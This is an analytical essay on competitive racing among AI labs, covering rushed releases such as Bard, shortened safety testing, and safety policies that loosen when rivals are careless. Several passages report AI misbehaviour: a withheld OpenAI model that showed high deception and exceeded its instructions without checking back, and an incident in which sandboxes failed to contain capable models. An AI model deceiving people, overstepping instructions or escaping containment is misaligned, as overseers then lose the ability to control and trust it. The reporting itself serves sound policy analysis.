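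In January 2018 Musk declared that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google", and he left its board the next month. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, testified about a staff meeting at which Musk explained his departure. Achiam testified that Musk feared another company would build AGI first and misuse it (The American Bazaar, 2026). Local News Matters reports that Musk said he wanted to build it faster than OpenAI was. Achiam said he told Musk this was reckless, and that Musk called him a jackass.

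If Achiam's account is right, this is a clear case of enmity making someone more willing to take risks. Achiam is not a neutral witness, because he still works for OpenAI, which Musk was suing. But he was describing a meeting that 50 to 60 people attended.

Brockman drew the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote to Musk that January, adding that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". Taken literally, his statement implies an enmity close to 0, much like Compton's view of a Nazi victory.

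Distrust of OpenAI then helped produce more competitors. Transformer reports that researchers alarmed by the pace of OpenAI's progress left to found Anthropic after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Musk started xAI in March 2023, according to OpenAI's (2024) timeline, five months after complaining to Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was a "bait and switch". At the trial, he argued that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

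Founding a company to counter a dangerous one can make the race worse, since adding teams usually raises the risk in the 2013 model. The founders may believe their company will be safer than the others (the saviour premium in Tan's model), but the older companies may respond by cutting their precautions.

AI company leaders now attack each other's character in public. Musk has called Altman a "liar" and a "swindler". After Musk offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI in 2025, Altman suggested Musk was just trying to slow down a competitor (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Todor Markov, an Anthropic researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told a court that Altman was "a person of low integrity", according to Fortune (2025).

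### What profit would also predict

Much of this behaviour would make sense even for companies that cared only about money and didn't think their rivals were dangerous. Jehiel and colleagues note that an employer will pay more for a star performer because of the harm the star would do at a competitor. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive" counteroffers to everyone who had joined. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000. Musk says that hiring Sutskever away from Google ended his friendship with Page.

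Starting a new company can also make its founders rich. Accusing a competitor of dishonesty hurts it, even when the accusation is sincere. Axios reports that when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for trying to restrict uses such as mass surveillance, rivals agreed to the terms Anthropic had turned down. A company that wanted only revenue would also have agreed to them.

Fearing one rival more than another does not prove distrust either, since one competitor may threaten a company's profits more than the rest do. Better evidence comes from cases where profit and distrust point in different directions:

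- **OpenAI in 2016 had almost no profit to lose.** It was a non-profit with no product, so a win for DeepMind would have cost it little money. Musk was still extremely worried.
- **Brockman and Sutskever offered to give up equity.** They told Musk they would give up their shares and personal control to keep working with him, but they objected to his having absolute control. They also admitted that the prospect of financial return had been driving their decisions, and had kept them from raising the problem sooner.
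- **OpenAI promised to help a rival it trusted.** In its 2018 charter, it undertook to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A company that cared only about profit would not want to keep that promise, but making it cost OpenAI nothing at the time, and OpenAI could decide for itself which projects qualified.
- **Musk wanted to continue against terrible odds.** In February 2018 he thought that even with Tesla's money, the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small but not zero. In some of the models that *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* reviews, even a tiny lead is enough to keep a rival out, so a follower interested only in profit would give up. An investor might still back a long shot if the prize was big enough.

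The first case is the hardest to explain by a profit motive, although Musk had a business interest in AI through Tesla. None of the four cases shows how much risk of catastrophe anyone would have accepted to stop DeepMind.

Distrust probably matters more than profit for people who take extinction seriously. In the first example, the firm counted only profit. It would lose 60 if a rival won and 100 in a catastrophe, so enmity was 0.6. If its owner also values being alive and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, the lost profit of 60 gives an enmity of only 0.06. If the owner also thinks a rival's win has a 20% chance of leading to a dictatorship half as bad as the catastrophe, the expected loss from that win rises by 100 and enmity rises to 0.16, so most of the risk the owner will accept comes from distrust.

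### Fear as a sales pitch

A sceptic can reply that founders talk about dangerous rivals because it brings in money, staff and political support, as it has for companies lobbying about China. The emails partly support this view. Altman's remark about Google came in a message asking what Musk thought of starting a new AI project, and Musk later donated $38 million to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Brockman listed his refusal to destroy the world in a race as one way to keep the "moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool.

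The founders also knew that their principles helped with recruitment. OpenAI presented itself as an open alternative to Google, but in January 2016 Sutskever told his colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk agreed.

But the private messages were not all sales pitches, which suggests that at least some of the fear was real. When Musk wrote about his stress over DeepMind, he was telling Brockman to pay whatever it took to hire the best people, and Musk was providing the money. Zilis was urging Musk to slow Hassabis down, not asking him for funds. Still, these messages are only a selection, made public through a lawsuit and OpenAI's posts defending itself.

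Talk of a dangerous rival can speed up a race even when the speaker doesn't believe the rival is dangerous, because the money it raises still buys computing power. And if Hassabis hears that his competitors consider him a potential dictator, he has more reason to worry about what they would do if they won.

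## What the launch of ChatGPT did to release decisions

The best-documented case of fear of a rival changing what a company releases began on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that attracted more than a million users in five days. Google had similar technology but had kept most of it from the public. Less than four months after ChatGPT's launch, Google released its own chatbot, Bard, although two of its reviewers had recommended blocking the release.

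The dangers in dispute were false answers, bias and bad advice, which are far from catastrophic, so the case can't be used to estimate e. But Google was making the same kind of comparison, between the harm its product might do and the harm of letting a rival get ahead.

### What Google and Meta had held back

Google announced the chatbot Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times investigation reprinted by Communications Today. From August 2022 the public could try a limited version of a later system, LaMDA, through an experimental app.

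Google was cautious partly for commercial reasons. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told staff that the company faced much more "reputational risk" from wrong answers than a small start-up, according to a CNBC report quoted on Slashdot. A chatbot that answers a question directly also leaves less room for advertisements than a page of search results, and Google might be liable if the answer did harm. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) adds that technology companies had been nervous since 2016, when Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in less than a day because users had prompted it to post racist messages.

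Meta had been careful too. Three months before ChatGPT, it released a chatbot called BlenderBot, which people found boring "because it was made safe", according to Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. In November 2022 Meta withdrew another system, Galactica, after three days of criticism that it summarized research inaccurately.

Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until the company forced her out in 2020, thought Google had been slow because it had no strong business reason to risk its reputation. She said that after ChatGPT, Google's leaders might see "a threat to their core business, so maybe they should take a risk".

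On this account, Google was like the company in the earlier example that had little to gain by winning but much to lose if its rival won, and so accepted far more risk once the rival was about to launch.

### Google's code red

Google changed its plans in nine days, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red" and decided to prepare a series of AI products immediately. The company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, returned at his invitation for several meetings and approved plans to add more chatbot features to the search engine. Another New York Times article, reprinted in Deccan Herald, reports that Google's slides listed more than 20 products for 2023.

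Pichai needed the support of the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives who reviewed new technology, and he sent Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, to get it. The council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out. Jen Gennai, who directed Google's Responsible Innovation group, later told her staff what Walker had said, and The New York Times reviewed a recording of her remarks. By her account, Walker told the executives that this was the company's priority and asked, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." He wanted AI projects fast-tracked, though some executives said they would maintain safety standards.

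Google then loosened several of its checks. It proposed a "green lane" to shorten the assessment of possible harms. Its slides still listed accuracy and safety as priorities for the search chatbot, but for other products the company would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it.

Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprinted Bloomberg investigation, gives the most specific example. Google scores products on their readiness for release, and in December Gennai told her group that some compromises might be necessary. Products still had to score 100% on child safety. On fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested that 80% or 85% might do instead of 99%, which would allow a shortfall 15 to 20 times as large.

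Employees also told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive the flaws of new products if the company called them "experiments".

### Who decided to release Bard

Google began promoting Bard in February 2023, and an answer it showed off was wrong. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost 9% of its market value that day, about $100 billion, while Microsoft's shares rose 3%, according to Tercek's *The AI Arms Race intensifies the bizarre dynamics*. Investors were probably reacting to the suggestion that Google had fallen behind, since the mistake itself could hardly have cost that much. Such a reaction gives a company reason both to check its answers and to hurry.

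Staff who tested Bard reported more serious problems. One said it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and another said its answers about scuba diving could kill someone. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message in which an employee called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it.

In March two members of Gennai's group submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the release. According to two people familiar with the process, Gennai took out the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Gennai disputes this, and told The New York Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks. She also said that reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business,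 who approved a limited launch with extra safeguards.

Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March. Nobody disputes that the reviewers objected and the launch went ahead. If Gennai is right that reviewers had no say over experiments, calling Bard an experiment had already removed one of the checks on it.

The reviewers may still have had some influence. Google said it released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates, and some employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Others told Bloomberg that managers had instructed ethics staff not to get in the way of the new AI tools. Most of these employees spoke anonymously, and many worked on ethics, so they may have been unusually critical. The recording of Gennai and her statements are stronger evidence.

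### Microsoft's gamble on Bing

Microsoft moved first, adding a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. The company's speed surprised Google, according to Mollman (2023).

But Microsoft had made its main decision before ChatGPT existed. It had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and in the summer of 2022 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. By then, ethicists and other employees had already warned in writing that a chatbot built on it could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. In October, Microsoft moved most of its Ethics and Society team to other groups. The few who remained joined the Bing team's daily meetings, and Microsoft laid them off in mid-March, about five weeks after Bing's chatbot launched.

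Natasha Crampton, who led responsible AI at Microsoft, said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics and that six years of preparation had allowed the company to move quickly. Five current and former employees said Microsoft had not enforced its guidelines consistently.

Problems appeared within days. Bing's chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and it threatened other users. Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns but soon began raising the limit. It kept the chatbot running, though it had withdrawn Tay in less than a day. The two cases aren't strictly comparable because Tay's messages were more offensive, but Microsoft also had far more reason to keep Bing's chatbot available.

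Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, described that reason in an internal email in March. He called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a new kind of product becomes the "long-term winner just because they got started first", sometimes by only weeks. He wrote the email after the Bing launch, so it did not cause that decision, but it shows how some people at Microsoft were thinking. His argument covers only harms that can be fixed later, which excludes a catastrophe.

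Fear of losing explains Microsoft's behaviour less well than Google's. Bing was a distant second in search, so Microsoft had few search customers to lose and many to win. A trusted agreement to keep chatbots out of search would have benefited Google greatly but Microsoft hardly at all.

Microsoft's gamble seemed to be succeeding commercially by October 2023, according to *Microsoft took a chance by igniting the AI race* (Meyer, 2023). It also kept pressure on Google. In April 2023, Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Bing as the search engine on its devices.

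### Shorter tests at OpenAI

OpenAI had its own disputes over who had to approve a release. Shivon Zilis, a board member when ChatGPT launched, testified in the *Musk v. OpenAI* trial in May 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" because nobody had told it about the release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

GPT-4, which followed in March 2023, is better evidence of caution. OpenAI gave testers six months with it, even though Google was hurrying to catch up for much of that time. But the testing started before ChatGPT came out, when OpenAI faced less competition, and Microsoft tried out GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's deployment safety board had approved it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the India test as one of the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to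 fire Altman briefly in 2023.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described another attempt to skip that safety board. She testified in a video deposition that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need the board's review (Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Sworn testimony is stronger evidence than an anonymous quotation, but it does not establish why Altman would have wanted to avoid the review. The judge dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*), but those were about OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict does not settle whether Murati was right.

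Testing time for later models was much shorter. In May 2024 OpenAI announced GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July The Washington Post reported that the safety team had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and that the company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to launch ahead of Google, which makes this one of the more direct links between a rival's plans and a shortened test.

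In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to evaluate new models, including its reasoning model o3. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the testing. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, they described less thorough tests and fewer resources, and sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one tester called the change "reckless" and that some researchers said OpenAI no longer rigorously tested whether its models could help with biological weapons. All three accounts rely on the same Financial Times investigation, so they do not corroborate one another.

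The fall in testing time from six months to a few days overstates how much care OpenAI gave up. The company told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations faster. It was also releasing models more often, so testers could reuse much of what they had learned from the previous model. Neither point answers the complaint about biological weapons, which was about dropping a test rather than speeding it up. Fortune (2025) reports that in the same month OpenAI wrote into its safety policy that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

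### Models that companies held back in 2026

By 2026 AI companies were also holding back models they could have sold. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before others had similar hacking tools. An outside review by Epoch AI found that the model was much better than earlier ones at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In June Anthropic released to the public Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards.

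OpenAI held back more of its work after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and would slow the model's development (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)).

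| When | What OpenAI held back | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | The Hugging Face incident |
| July and August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release | To make research environments more secure and extend monitoring |
| From August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | To gather more evidence that the model would behave as intended |
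| September | GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Deception, and going beyond what users had asked |

The first three rows come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, and the company described "great cost and delays" to its research. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It had released the model with stronger safeguards by 11 September, five weeks after announcing the slowdown.

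On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to exceed its instructions without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had also become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that improvement against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The persistence that made the model more useful may also have made it less safe, which would be an example of the safety-performance trade-off.

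These decisions show that companies sometimes hold back a model despite competition, but they don't show that enmity was low. A company with high enmity will still hold back a model if its tests put the risk above p*. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, so shelving the next version did not leave the market to its rivals. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI may also have had few sales to lose in the meantime. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by mid-September heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

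Outside pressure had also grown. Siddiqui mentions resignations and public warnings by former researchers, and OpenAI announced that it was shelving the model the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A company under such pressure might hold back a flawed model to protect its reputation, which was also Google's reason for holding back Meena.

In a race, a delay in training sets a company back more than a delay in release, because a developer can use an unreleased model for its own research. In November 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of building it, at least six weeks late. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and was not responding to a particular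 security incident. Six weeks is only about a fifth of Chinese developers' usual lag, but OpenAI and Google are close enough behind Anthropic that the delay could let one of them overtake it.

### Fear, demand and confidence

ChatGPT gave Google two reasons to change course. It threatened the search business, which brought in $149 billion, and it showed that millions of people wanted a chatbot and would put up with its mistakes. Even a company with no rivals might have released a chatbot after learning that.

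Suppose launching a chatbot would cost Google 4 in lost advertising and an expected 3 in scandals, and would bring in 1. Google should wait. It should still wait if ChatGPT's popularity raises the expected revenue to 5, because the total cost is 7. But if a rival's chatbot will take the 4 in advertising whatever Google does, that loss no longer affects the decision, much as the shared catastrophe doesn't in Tan's model. Launching then adds only the expected 3 in scandals, which is worth accepting for revenue of 5 but not for 1. With these invented numbers, Google launches only because it has both a rival and strong demand, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the decision each one explains.

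Growing confidence in the technology is a less plausible explanation for Google's change of plans. Its chatbots cannot have become much safer in the nine days it took Pichai to change those plans, and the reviewers who examined Bard in March still thought it wasn't ready. Google may have become more confident that the public would forgive mistakes, but one of its employees thought people were lenient towards OpenAI because it was new and had "fewer sins to pay for".

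There is some evidence that Google would have released a chatbot even without ChatGPT. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, said the company had planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of 2022, and employees had been proposing chat features for search for years. ChatGPT may therefore have affected the timing of Google's launch and the amount of checking beforehand more than the decision to launch.

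Meta is a rough comparison for Google because it had its own chatbot but no search engine to protect. Meta's employees wrote memos urging faster approvals, while at Google the pressure came from the chief executive. One would expect this difference if the threat to search mattered most, but the two companies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much.

Money and fear are even harder to separate in the later cases. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that about 40% of the American stock market was tied to AI by July 2026, and that companies and policymakers feared a US-only slowdown would give China the lead. A company that missed a launch could lose investors as well as customers, and both losses would be worst if a rival launched instead.

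OpenAI acknowledges the effect of rivals. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman defend competition as a source of progress and choice. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they also argue that a lab that holds back on its own can lose ground, and they say OpenAI's pause in training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI accepted that disadvantage for a two-week pause, but when Altman raised a broader safety pause at a staff meeting in September, he talked about coordinating it with rival labs.

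## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI had written the same worry about losing ground into its safety rules in April 2025. The leading AI companies publish policies that name the abilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards a model with those abilities must have. These public promises should make it harder for a company to weaken its safeguards when a rival pulls ahead, but in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, some of the company's duties depend on how careful other developers are.

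### How a rival's risk enters a promise

A company can promise a fixed safety level, such as 0.99, regardless of what its rivals do. If it promises only to be as careful as its rivals, its required level drops to 0.95 as soon as a rival's does, even though its own model has not changed.

When a company relaxes its safeguards because a rival's are weaker, how much harm this does depends on the danger. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon will look for the capable model with the weakest safeguards. Once a rival has released a capable model with weak safeguards, the company's own safeguards prevent fewer attacks, so relaxing them adds less risk.

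Loss of control is different, because each company's system could escape separately. If two companies each run a 1% risk of losing control, the chance of a catastrophe is about 2%. It rises to 6% if one company moves to a 5% risk, and to almost 10% if the other follows, so the follower adds nearly as much danger as the company that loosened its commitments first.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

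OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI models' ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, to hack, and to speed up AI research. Before releasing a model with "High" capability in any of these areas, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If the capability is "Critical", OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development.

OpenAI may require less of itself if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

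- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly.
- Its safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to back this up.

The exception applies only to the same area of risk, so OpenAI can't loosen its protections against biological weapons in response to a rival's careless hacking model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders. None of the three conditions requires anyone outside OpenAI to agree.

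A bystander would also ask OpenAI to stay safer than its rival, so this condition does not let enmity justify extra risk, provided OpenAI's system displaces the rival's. If both systems end up in use, their risks add up, and the bystander has to rely on the condition about overall risk.

It may be hard to tell whether OpenAI has kept to these conditions, because a change in safeguards is hard to judge if the starting level is vague. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the policy isn't much of a commitment because it sets no level of assurance for the safeguards.

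OpenAI's advisory group also takes rivals into account in ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. It considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning dangerous models that other companies have already released. The three conditions don't apply to this judgement, so a careless rival could lead OpenAI to lower its standard without having to announce an exception. OpenAI does, however, promise to publish its reasoning for major releases.

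The exception may not last in its present form. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). When OpenAI explained that month why it was slowing its own development, it did not cite anything a rival had done.

### Anthropic's refusal to commit alone

Anthropic used to make a safety commitment that did not depend on what rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated a 2023 commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had committed to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

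Anthropic replaced this promise in February 2026. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic may therefore go ahead even if it thinks AI systems like its own pose a high risk to the world. It can argue that its systems add relatively little to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it relies on this argument, it must publish how its abilities and precautions compare with its competitors', the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally approve these risk reports. When the argument plays a major role, the board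 and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve them too.

Anthropic also promises to be stricter in certain situations. Two of its promises concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or which come with a doubling of the pace of AI progress:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
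- **All competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.
- **A competitor finds a better precaution.** If Anthropic could copy it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do as well, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close race against a careless rival, where the temptation to cut precautions is strong. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases. One careless competitor also releases it from the promise to match the careful ones. If four competitors each had an independent 80% chance of proving that they were careful, all four would succeed only 41% of the time.

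Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable, and the answer isn't obvious. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, says Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

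Anthropic's promise about what it will do if it is clearly in the lead probably does not bind it now, because OpenAI and Google are close behind. When a rival is close and careless, OpenAI's policy is stricter about safeguards, which must stay better than the rival's, while Anthropic's is stricter about who must approve the decision. Safeguards only slightly better than a reckless company's give little protection, but approval from directors and trustees does not guarantee any level of safety.

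Google DeepMind's and Meta's commitments also depend on rivals, but less explicitly. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended some precautions to the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Under that test, a Meta model could drop to a lower risk level if a rival released a model that made the same attack possible.

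### How loosening can spread

Suppose companies A and B each start with a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, and B's policy lets it relax its safeguards when a rival does.

1. Company A drops a test to meet a launch date, and its risk rises to 3%.
2. Company B confirms this, invokes its clause and moves to 3% as well.
3. Critics attack A. It replies that B, which is known for its caution, now accepts the same risk, so 3% must be normal for the industry. It then relaxes further, to 5%.
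4. B's clause applies again.

Where B ends up depends on the wording of its promise:

| B's promise | A at 3% | A at 5% | A at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match A | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| Stay safer than A | Just under 3% | Just under 5% | Just under 10% |
| Add at most 1 point each time | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Add at most 1 point in total | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Never exceed 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

A fixed minimum standard or a limit on the total added risk stops the chain and removes A's excuse, since B never follows A very far. A limit on each step only slows the chain. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could do either, because it does not specify whether to measure a change against the original situation or the one left by the previous change.

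A promise to stay safer than the rival works better when both companies make it. If B's catastrophe risk were just under 3%, A could not use B's move to justify going to 5%, because A would have to be safer than B. B's promise fails when A has made none, and a company without a promise is also the most likely to be careless.

### Whether a careful company should hold back alone

Anthropic defends its policy by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic considers this likely enough to prepare for, but does not claim that it has happened yet.

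Suppose a careful company's system carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's carries 10%. If the careful company's lead keeps the rival from launching, staying in the race cuts the total risk from 10% to 2%. If both launch, staying in raises it from 10% to about 12%. If the careful company's research also lowered the rival's risk to 7%, the total would be about 9%. The case for staying in therefore depends on whether the careful company can stop its rival from launching or make it safer, and every company has an interest in believing that it can.

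One objection is that such clauses make every company's promise as weak as the weakest company's. A careless newcomer with a powerful model could trigger OpenAI's exception and end Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors, even if the newcomer had made no promises itself.

Every company can also use the argument at the same time. If five companies each run an independent 2% risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. If any one company dropped out, the chance would still be 7.8%, so each can truthfully say that about four-fifths of the danger would exist without it. No company can remove the others' risk alone, but the five could remove it by acting together.

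In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi criticises Anthropic for abandoning earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. An unconditional promise is less useful if a company rewrites it once it becomes hard to keep. With a clause about competitors, everyone at least knows in advance when the company may relax its commitment.

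Conditional promises can also encourage caution. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors gives them a reason to show that they are careful, and OpenAI's 2018 pledge to assist a trustworthy rival similarly rewards trustworthiness. But Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether its competitors are careful.

### Rules that apply whatever rivals do

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor to check them again, and make an independent board committee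 responsible for making sure problems get fixed.

The accord contains no exception for careless rivals, but it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord also sets a procedure rather than a safety level, so an auditor could find that a company's controls work as intended just after the company has lowered its standards. The competitor clauses require companies to judge how careful their rivals are. The audits could help with this, but each company's auditors report to its own board.

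The accord sets no limit on speed either. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan finds that it would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much as before from going faster. But if all three labs in the model raised the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5% to 25%, the risk from racing would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% under a common pace.

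State laws bind companies more firmly, but they mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue, but under both laws a company must keep reporting incidents even if a rival stops.

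Companies still write the frameworks themselves. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law and European rules, and it covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the newer framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, with no exception for careless rivals. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and its risk assessments may draw on market analyses and on what it learns from other deployed models.

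Both companies want governments to do more. Anthropic would like third parties to decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether those developers' arguments are good enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for harmonised rules on transparency and accountability, and for collective action among labs to pace development. The legislation that Amodei proposed in November would let the American government block risky training. If the government used that power consistently, it would work like the fixed limit in the table, because no company could loosen its precautions by pointing to another. But an American law would not stop a Chinese developer from training a dangerous model, so the United States as a whole could still use the argument about careless rivals.

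## Experiments on racing and safety

A company's promises and past releases don't show how much of its behaviour comes from fear of a rival, because demand, money and confidence in the technology all change together. In a laboratory race, researchers set what players can win and lose, so they could vary how bad it is to lose while keeping everything else the same, but the main experiments on AI races have varied the risk instead.

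### Where the game comes from

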